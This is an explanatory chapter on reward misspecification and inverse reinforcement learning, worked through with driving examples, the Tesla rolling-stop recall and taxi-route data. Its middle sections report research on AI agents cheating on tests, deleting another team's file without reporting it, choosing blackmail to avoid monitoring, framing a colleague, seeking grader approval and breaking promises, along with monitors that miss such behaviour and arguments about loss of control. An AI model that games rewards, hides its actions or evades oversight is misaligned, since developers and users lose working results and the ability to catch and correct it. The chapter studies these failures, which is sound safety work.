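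If crashes have zero weight, the planner will choose a plan with any number of them to make the smallest saving elsewhere. Plan D saves 0.55 euros in time and fuel compared with Plan A but adds 36 crashes per million trips. The weaker planner did little harm because it considered only ordinary plans, which were all fairly safe. Even a tenth of the correct weight on crashes would have kept the car on Plan A, because Plan D would then cost 11.45 euros and Plan A 8.40.

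Researchers use *proxy* for the cost or reward that a system optimises, to distinguish it from the one its designer intended. A mismatch between the two is a *misspecification*. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy while doing badly on the intended objective.

### Weights, measures and scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts these mismatches into three kinds and illustrates them with traffic. Suppose a city wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, to reduce carbon emissions. A proxy with the wrong weights includes both but counts acceleration too little. A proxy with the wrong measure substitutes a quantity that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed for average commute time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places. For example, if the city monitors speed only on highways,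 the system can push congestion onto local streets.

To see how much harm such errors do, the researchers built nine proxies for the true rewards in four simulated tasks: controlling a few automated cars among human-like drivers, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game River Raid. For each proxy, they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They then scored the trained policies on both the proxy and the true reward.

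| Task | What is wrong with the proxy | Kind of error | Did true reward fall in larger models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Measure | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |
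| Pandemic | Penalises illness too little | Weights | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Measure | Yes, abruptly |
| River Raid | Counts smooth movement too little | Weights | No |
| River Raid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Measure | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of the cost of treatment | Measure | Yes, gradually |

Only one of the four errors in weights did harm, compared with four of the five errors in measure or scope. Nine cases that the researchers constructed themselves can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the example of Plan D, where a weight one-tenth the right size was far safer than no weight.

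### The car on the ramp

The clearest harmful case occurs where a ramp joins a highway. The learning program controls the car on the ramp, and a standard model of human driving controls the more numerous cars already on the highway. The program should keep the average commute short, but its reward is the average speed of all the cars.

Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. The cars on the highway no longer had to brake for it, so the average speed went up, but the average commute became much longer because the passengers in the stopped car never arrived.

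The two measures can favour different behaviour. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows everyone to 80 km/h, the average speed is 80 km/h. If the car on the ramp stops and the others drive at 90 km/h, the average is 85.5 km/h. The stopped car lowers the average by only 4.5 km/h however long it waits, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its travel time grows with every minute.

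The researchers also made the policies more capable in ways other than increasing their size. In the traffic task, they let the program control acceleration in finer steps, and the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about the same. In River Raid, they trained a program for longer on the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward dropped. The table, which covers only the effect of size, lists this proxy as harmless.

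Because the drops are abrupt, tests on small networks may not reveal that a larger one will fail. A designer who saw a series of small networks merge acceptably on the ramp could have concluded that a larger one would merge better.

### Proxies that did no harm

The other River Raid proxy shows why a wrong reward sometimes works well. It rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised shooting, though the true score comes partly from destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but steered better, survived much longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so their true score rose. (Some of the agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, which earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing.)

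Whether an error is harmful can also depend on whose objective counts as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, which the proxy rewarded, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues scored this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. They priced an emergency visit at 1,350 dollars and a unit of insulin at 32 cents, so preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. A patient with good insurance might well prefer the larger network.

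### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, because faster traffic usually means shorter trips and drivers rarely stop permanently on a ramp. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this observation to define reward hacking. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

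The definition excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal, and it gives a threshold for failure. An earlier definition of an "unhackable" proxy allowed only rescaled copies of the true reward. Under the newer definition, the correlation also depends on the behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues found that speed and commute time agreed when the automated cars drove like people. Pan and colleagues found that the two rewards were negatively correlated when they sampled the driving of their own learning programs in the merging task.

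The proposed remedy is to optimise the proxy minus a penalty for reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Let $V$ and $\tilde V$ be the average true and proxy rewards of a policy, $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_b$, and $r$ their correlation there. Let $\chi^2$ measure how differently the new policy $\pi$ divides its time among situations and actions. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows quickly if $\pi$ spends time where $\pi_b$ seldom goes. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

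$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_b)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde V(\pi)-\tilde V(\pi_b)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.8, which makes $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ equal to 0.6. If the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the same gain requires a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may fall.

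A simpler penalty, common in chatbot training, compares the probabilities of actions and ignores the situations they lead to. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes almost the same actions as the base policy, so the penalty stays small even as the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

The researchers compared several penalties on the tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. In the insulin task they reversed the roles, so the proxy gave priority to saving money and the true reward was the patient's health. The table gives the true reward for each training method, and numbers closer to zero are better. The "penalised proxy" uses the $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions.

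| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalised proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the traffic task, optimising the proxy alone gave a result about 25 times worse than human-like driving. With the penalty, the policy achieved more than four-fifths of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only about a tenth in the pandemic task. Penalising differences in actions did nearly as well in the traffic task but brought no real improvement in the other two.

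These results are a best case because they come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. The method also can't produce behaviour that the base policy never shows, because $\chi^2$ would be infinite. This limit may be acceptable for an automated car, which doesn't need to discover ways of driving that no person has tried.

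### Tesla's rolling stops

In 2022, Tesla had to withdraw a feature that made this sort of trade-off. It had programmed some of its cars to pass through certain junctions without stopping, although every road into them had a stop sign. Tesla described the feature in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator. The feature was part of a test version of the company's "Full Self-Driving" software, and the recall covered 53,822 cars.

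The design was deliberate and fairly cautious. A car could roll through at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h) only if the driver had switched the feature on, the car was already below that speed, all the roads had limits of 30 miles an hour or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Many human drivers also roll through to save a little time. But the law requires a full stop even at an empty junction, and according to the filing, entering without one may increase the risk of a collision.

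Tesla released the feature in October 2020. In January 2022 it met the regulator twice, and the day after the second meeting it decided to disable the feature, which it planned to do with a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused. The error was easy to correct, but cars had been driving with the feature for 15 months.

Tesla's engineers wrote the conditions themselves and the car did what they intended, so the filing doesn't describe a learning program that found a loophole. The mistake was in what the engineers intended, which gave too little weight to the law.

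A year later, Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla, under pressure from the regulator, had issued a much larger recall of 362,758 cars. The cars sometimes failed to stop fully at stop signs, drove straight on from turn-only lanes, and didn't always follow speed limits. A car may run a stop sign because of a badly chosen cost or because it didn't recognise the sign, and it's not possible to tell which from the behaviour alone.

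### Agents that cheat

Wrong rewards are now a practical problem for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as by running tests on the code an agent writes. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing correct code, but an agent can also pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers.

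In December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

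The exact rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 per cent, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. But no plausible measurement error would explain a gap between 1 per cent and 60 per cent.

Other tests give rates between these extremes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks with set limits and counted any banned shortcut as cheating. Every model it tested for cheating did so at least sometimes. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 9.1 per cent for Claude 4.7 Opus and 11.4 to 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models, over 475 runs each.

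These results don't show that the most capable models cheat most, which Pan and colleagues' experiment might lead one to expect. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as its predecessor, Opus 5, whose cheating rate was 14.1 per cent. The institute's explanation, quoted by The Decoder, is that cheating depends heavily on the "specifics of the techniques used to train the model" and not only on capability. Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed as they enlarged the networks, whereas developers change the rewards and the rest of the training along with the model, so a newer model can be more capable and still cheat less.

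### What a hackable reward teaches

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training on low-stakes hacks led models to new kinds of hack and sometimes to wider misbehaviour.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an openly available language model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that honest solutions would fail, and included hints about ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so almost every time. They then put the trained models in situations unrelated to coding tests. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the company to expand the model's role.

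The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations, while models trained on a version without the loopholes did not. A change in the training instructions also made a large difference. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but afterwards they scored about as well on the wider tests as models that had never learned it. (An earlier replication by other researchers had found no such benefit, so the method may depend on the model or the set-up.)

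The researchers also tried to prevent the wider harm by first training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating when questioned, and it held to this view in debate. But after the same coding training it behaved even worse than the models without the documents, so its stated view of cheating did not predict what it would learn from cheating. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models, on a scale where higher is worse.

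### A correct cost is not enough

In these experiments, two models could cheat equally well and earn the same reward, yet behave differently elsewhere, so the reward did not determine everything they learned. For the same reason, even a perfectly written cost function may not produce a system that pursues it.

Training adjusts a policy according to its score in the situations that occur in training, so it can't distinguish between two policies that score the same there but would act differently elsewhere. In a well-known example, a game-playing program earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right, even though nothing was wrong with the reward. Similarly, a car that trains only in a city where the left lane is always quickest may learn to keep left, even if its cost function penalises travel time.

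In every training task, a high score comes with the approval of whatever does the grading. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether a model had learned to pursue that approval (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They trained one copy of the model on artificial documents saying that graders reward one style of code while the user, or the developer, prefers another, and a second copy on documents with the two styles swapped. If the first copy then uses the style its documents say graders reward in 70 per cent of its programs, and the second copy uses that same style in 30 per cent, the 40-point gap measures how far the model favours the grader's preference.

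The researchers applied the test to successive versions of a model from one OpenAI training run, before any safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its preference between other authorities changed little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept the promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

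To check the method, the researchers also applied it to a model that others had deliberately trained to cheat. That model sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Their main experiment covers a single training run without safety training, so it can't show how common this tendency is in released models. But it shows that a model can learn to optimise for the grading itself. Such a model might behave differently where it expected no grading, even if the grader never made a mistake.

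### From wrong objectives to catastrophe

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that mistakes of this kind could become catastrophic if machines grow much more capable than people. He attributes the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective. The objective will leave out things that people care about, and a powerful optimiser may sacrifice them, as the planner did with Plan D. Correcting the objective would then be difficult, because almost any goal gives the machine a reason to avoid being switched off. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has turned it off.

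In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, described two ways AI could lead to disaster. In the slower one, machines become very good at improving what people can measure, such as by reducing reported crimes, while what people actually want, such as safety, gets worse. People gradually lose the ability to notice or change course. In the faster one, training produces systems that seek influence because influence helps them score well. These systems behave well only while people can still correct them.

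Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, disputed the argument in a public exchange with Russell in 2019. He expected mistakes, as with any new technology, and pointed out that early cars had no seat belts. But he thought engineers would find and correct the mistakes, and that nobody competent would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

The evidence so far supports part of this reply. Tesla could remove its rolling stops with a software update, Anthropic's newer model cheats less than its older one, and closing the loopholes in Jose and Stastny's coding tasks prevented the wider misbehaviour. Each correction depended on someone noticing the error while it was still easy to fix.

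It can be hard to notice that a system is optimising the wrong cost. Pan and colleagues tested three automatic detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. On the merging task with the speed proxy, the detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 53, 55 and 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Asking the system is also unreliable. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

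Rejecting one agent's cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 per cent of agents cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with no earlier work to copy, at 70 per cent compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen none.

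None of these experiments involved a system that people couldn't switch off, so they don't test the last step of Russell's argument. They are more relevant to whether developers can rely on finding errors first. That is doubtful if a system behaves well because it expects to be graded. Such a system will also do well on the tests meant to expose it, and penalising its misbehaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend that developers check successive versions of a model for this tendency during training, instead of waiting until after its release.

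## How is a cost function computed from demonstrations?

The driver's choice of Plan B only narrowed the value of avoiding one crash per million trips to between 0.25 and 3.4 euros, but a planner needs a single number. Any method has to compare the expert's behaviour with an enormous number of alternatives, then choose one cost function from the many that fit the demonstrations. Researchers published three influential methods between 2000 and 2008, and most later methods extend one of them.

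### One inequality for each alternative action

Ng and Russell began with tasks small enough for a computer to list every state, and assumed that the observer knows what the expert does in each one. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* they characterised all the reward functions that make such a policy optimal. A reward function qualifies if and only if it satisfies

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

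for every action $a$ that the expert did not choose.

Here $R$ is a list of rewards, one for each state. The label $a_1$ stands for the expert's action in each state, so it can mean braking in one state and changing lane in another. $P_{a_1}$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the expert's action in state $i$ leads to state $j$. $P_a$ is the same table for another action. The discount factor is $\gamma$, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sign $\ge$ applies to each state separately.

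Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the inequality in two steps. Let $v$ list the long-run value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward that the expert collects from there on. That value is the reward in the state itself plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next:

$$v = R + \gamma P_{a_1} v \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

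The expert's policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to states with a higher value. That means $P_{a_1} v \ge P_a v$ in every state, and substituting the formula for $v$ gives the inequality.

Knowing that the expert acts optimally may reveal little about the reward, as an example with a two-lane road shows. One lane is clear and the other has a slow lorry in it. The expert's action always leads to the clear lane, the only other action always leads to the lane behind the lorry, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Staying in the clear lane for ever is worth $R_{\text{clear}}(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10R_{\text{clear}}$. Spending one step behind the lorry and then moving to the clear lane for good is worth $R_{\text{lorry}} + 9R_{\text{clear}}$. Because the expert is optimal, the first value must be at least as large as the second, so $R_{\text{clear}} \ge R_{\text{lorry}}$.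 This is the only constraint on the reward. Even a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, since every policy is then optimal.

### Choosing one reward with a linear programme

To pick a useful reward from all those that pass, Ng and Russell added two preferences. The reward should separate the expert's action from its closest rival as clearly as possible, and it should be simple. Written out, the problem is to maximise

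$$\sum_i \min_{a \ne a_1} \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;-\; \lambda \sum_i |R_i|,$$

where $P_a(i)$ is row $i$ of the table $P_a$. The reward must satisfy the inequality, and no entry of $R$ may exceed a limit $R_{\max}$ in size.

The first sum adds up, over all states, how much better the expert's action is than the next best one. The second sum, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises large rewards and tends to push most of them to exactly zero, which leaves a simple reward function, such as one with a reward only at the destination. Without the limit $R_{\max}$, doubling every reward would double every gap, and the best rewards would be infinitely large.

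This is a linear programme, or at least software can easily rewrite it as one. In a linear programme, the objective and all the constraints are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard software solves such problems quickly, without getting stuck at a second-best answer.

On the two-lane road, the gap is $R_{\text{clear}} - R_{\text{lorry}}$ in each of the two states. If $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is less than 2, the programme gives the clear lane a reward of 1 and the lorry's lane −1. If $\lambda$ is more than 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and both rewards are zero. The programme therefore identifies which lane the driver prefers, but the analyst's settings determine the sizes of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and give a procedure for setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

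They also tested the method on a grid of 16 by 16 squares, where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The software recovered a reward in 1.65 seconds, while other IRL methods typically need minutes for a grid of this size. Its cosine similarity to the true reward was 0.85, where 1 means the same pattern and a random guess would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward chose the expert's action in 94 per cent of states. (The inequality allows ties, which may account for the other 6 per cent.)

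The main reason to revive a method from 2000, ahead of its speed, is that many newer methods search in small steps and can stop at different answers on different runs. This is a problem for psychologists and neuroscientists who base further experiments on the reward they infer for an animal.

The method works poorly when the expert's goal changes. An animal that fetches food and then water may go left from one spot and, a minute later, go right from the same spot. The programme is then likely to return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues handle this by splitting the recording into stretches and computing a separate reward for each. In their example, a snake chases a target that jumps to a random square each time the snake reaches it. They gave the software the times when the target moved, which an experimenter would usually have to estimate.

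### Guess, solve and compare

Someone observing a real driver has only some recorded trips rather than a complete policy, and can't list every state of a highway. Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for this case. According to The Gradient, the computer starts with a random policy, finds feature weights under which the expert does better than that policy, and solves the task for those weights. It adds the resulting policy to a list and repeats, each time looking for weights under which the expert does better than every policy on the list.

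Abbeel and Ng turned this loop into an algorithm that provably ends with a policy about as good as the expert's. It works with feature expectations, the average totals of each feature, and it has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. The weights must have a total length of at most 1, since otherwise larger weights would inflate the margin.
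3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 also has a simpler version. The computer finds a mixture of the listed policies whose feature expectations are close to the expert's, and uses the difference between the two sets of expectations as the new weights. Following a mixture means picking one of the policies at random before each trip, with a set probability for each.

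The three plans show how the simpler version runs. The expert always takes Plan B, and the loop happens to start with Plan A. The weights below are cost weights, so a positive weight means the feature is bad.

| Round | Closest mixture so far | Weight on minutes | Weight on crashes | Weight on fuel | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All A | −4 | 2 | 0.5 | C |
| 2 | 65% A, 35% C | 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.22 | B |

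In the first round, the expert takes four minutes longer than Plan A, has two fewer crashes per million trips and uses 0.50 euros less fuel. The loop therefore gives trip time a negative weight, as if the expert preferred long trips. Plan C has the lowest cost under these weights, but it takes 32 minutes, far longer than the expert's trips. In the second round, the mixture of A and C closest to the expert averages 24.25 minutes, 3.12 crashes and 2.72 euros of fuel. The expert does better on all three, so all three weights become positive. Plan B has the lowest cost under the new weights and matches the expert exactly, so the loop ends.

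The plan is right, but the weights may be wrong. Dividing them all by the fuel weight converts them to euros, giving 1.14 euros for a minute of time and 5.14 euros for avoiding one crash per million trips. If the driver's real prices are 0.25 and 1, the first estimate is more than four times too high and the second about five times. Measuring time in hours would have given different weights again, because the units affect which mixture is closest.

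### Why matching the averages is enough

Wrong weights do no harm here because the guarantee doesn't depend on them. If the learned policy $\pi$ has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, the two total rewards are nearly equal for any weights at all. In symbols, if the distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and the expert's $\mu_E$ is at most $\epsilon$, and the length of the true weights $w$ is at most 1, then

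$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

Nobody has to know $w$ to use this. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward and that the guarantee covers only performance. The bound also applies only under the conditions in which the observer computed the averages. If roadworks add ten minutes to Plan B, as in the earlier example, Plans A and C cost exactly the same at the recovered prices, about 46 euros each. At the driver's real prices, C is cheaper, at 11.70 euros compared with 12.00 for A.

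The bound assumes that the expert's real reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If it isn't, the learned policy can fall short by an amount proportional to the part of the reward the features miss. The bound also limits the difference in both directions, so a policy that matches a mediocre driver's averages will perform about as poorly as that driver.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features, the discounting and $\epsilon$, but not on the number of states. They also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's averages. With 15 features, their formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations for 95 per cent confidence that the shortfall is at most a tenth of the largest possible reward. This is a worst-case figure. In practice, on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with rewards in a few regions, the algorithm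 came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while three simpler methods that copied the expert's actions needed many more or never came that close.

### Five ways to drive on a highway

Their best-known experiment used a driving simulator. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres a second (56 miles an hour), faster than all the other traffic, and the program could steer it into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Since the car couldn't brake, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. The features were the lane the car was in, or the side of the road it had left, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

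One of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person then looked through the resulting policies and picked one. That last step has a reason. The theory promises that at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the expert, but it doesn't identify which one. (A computer can avoid the manual choice by following the closest mixture.)

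| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Learned reward weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
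| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

These are reward weights, so a negative number means that the program avoids collisions. The signs match the driving styles. The collision weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars, although that driver spent as much time in collisions as the one who left the verge to hit them. A program that only counted collisions could not have distinguished these two drivers. The first driver differed by staying in the middle lane all the time, and the learned reward weight for that lane was large, at +0.813.

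Other weights make less sense. For the driver who kept to the right lane and dodged onto the verge, the learned reward gives the left lane a weight of −0.057 but driving off the left side of the road only −0.005. Few people would write a reward that penalises the left lane eleven times as heavily as the grass beside it. The demonstrator never drove on either, so the recording contained no information about which was worse. The learned policy performed well because it also avoided both.

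Some of the learned policies matched the demonstrations only loosely. The nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane and 47 per cent in the right, while the learned policy spent 32 per cent in the middle and 58 per cent in the right. Because nobody had written a true reward for any of the styles, Abbeel and Ng could only compare averages and watch the videos. The experiment shows that two minutes of driving can be enough to reproduce a recognisable style in a simple simulator, but it is weaker evidence that the weights describe what the driver wanted.

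### When no cost makes every trip optimal

Real drivers choose different plans on different days. Suppose experts choose Plan A on 10 per cent of trips, B on 70 per cent and C on 20 per cent. If every trip was optimal, all three plans must tie for the lowest cost. With fuel counted at its price in euros, they tie only if time costs 0.025 euros a minute and crashes cost −0.2, which would mean the drivers prefer to crash. It is much more likely that they sometimes choose a plan that doesn't have the lowest cost.

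Abbeel and Ng's method can handle such data by mixing policies, but on a real road network many different mixtures have the same averages, and the method gives no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a reason. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. Of all the ways of assigning probabilities to routes that reproduce the drivers' average features, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because any other would favour some routes for reasons that the features don't contain. The result is a simple formula:

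$$P(\text{plan}) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost(plan)}}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all plans, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Plans with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a plan's probability by about 2.7. The model allows for mistakes but treats expensive ones as rare. Rust had used a similar exponential formula for Harold Zurcher's bus engines two decades earlier.

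### One update, worked through

The computer starts with a guess at the weights and adjusts it until the recorded trips are as probable as possible. Take $w_t = 0.25$ and $w_r = 1$ as the guess:

| Plan | Cost (euros) | $e^{-\text{cost}}$, relative to Plan B | Model's probability | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.00 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 10.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| C | 11.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

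Weighting each plan's crashes by the model's probabilities gives an average of 2.19 crashes per million trips. The experts' average is 0.1 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 2.10. The experts crash less often, so crashes must matter more to them than the guessed weights imply, and $w_r$ should rise. Their trips take slightly longer, averaging 25.2 minutes against the model's 25.0, so time must matter slightly less to them and $w_t$ should fall.

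The size of each change is proportional to the mismatch:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(\text{model's average} - \text{observed average}),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $\eta = 0.01$, one update moves $w_r$ from 1 to about 1.001 and $w_t$ from 0.25 to about 0.248. This difference of averages is the slope of the log-probability of the recorded trips, so each small step makes the recordings more probable.

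After many updates the weights settle at $w_t = 0.27$ and $w_r = 1.27$. These experts act as if an hour cost about 16.40 euros and a crash 1.27 million. The weight on time ends above its starting point even though the first update lowered it. As $w_r$ rises, the model moves trips from Plan A to the slower, safer plans. This pushes its average time past 25.2 minutes, so $w_t$ has to rise to bring the average back down.

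With three plans and two adjustable weights, the final model reproduces the shares of 10, 70 and 20 per cent exactly. With thousands of routes it can't match every share, but it still matches the averages. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore applies too, and the learned policy does as well on average as the experts did, whatever the experts' real weights were.

The formula also gives a meaning to the overall size of the weights, which earlier methods left the analyst to choose. Doubling every weight would leave the ranking of the plans unchanged but make the lowest-cost plan much more probable. The larger the weights, the more consistently the driver chooses low-cost plans. The three-plan example fixes this scale in advance by keeping the fuel weight at 1, whereas Ziebart and colleagues left all their weights free.

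### Taxis in Pittsburgh

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the averages in two passes over the map. The first pass works backwards from the destination. For each stretch of road, it adds up $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all the ways of finishing the trip from there, using the sums already computed for the next stretches. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The second pass works forwards from the start, using those probabilities to calculate how often the model's drivers use each road. Multiplying each road's features by how often it is used, then adding up the results, gives the averages for the update.

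The calculation is exact when the result of each action is certain, as it nearly is for a turn at a junction. When chance plays a larger part, the method uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

They applied it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 stretches of road. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they used a fifth of the remaining trips to fit a model with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips. The model's most probable route shared at least 90 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route in 53 per cent of trips. The figure was 43 per cent for predicting the fastest route, and 47 per cent for a method that, like Ng and Russell's, looks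 for the largest margin between the expert and the alternatives.

The weights learned from the drivers are easy to interpret when converted to seconds. For example, each additional stretch of road adds 1.4 seconds to a route's cost, on top of the cost of the road's other features, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

Some methods assign probabilities to the choice at each junction instead of to whole routes, which can make the layout of the junctions look like a driver's preference. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first turn. A driver with no preference should take each route a third of the time. But a model that splits the probability evenly at each junction gives a half to the route that branches off alone and a quarter to each of the other two. On the taxi data, this kind of model reached 50 to 51 per cent by the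 same measure, compared with 53 per cent for the model that assigns probabilities to whole routes.

Researchers still use the approach. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that alternates between updating a reward and updating a policy until the policy's average features match those in the records.

### A range of costs instead of one

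All three methods return a single set of weights, without indicating how much to trust it. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed computing a probability for every possible reward function. The calculation starts with a *prior*, the probability assigned to each reward function before observing the expert. It multiplies each prior probability by the probability that an expert with that reward function would have acted as recorded, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

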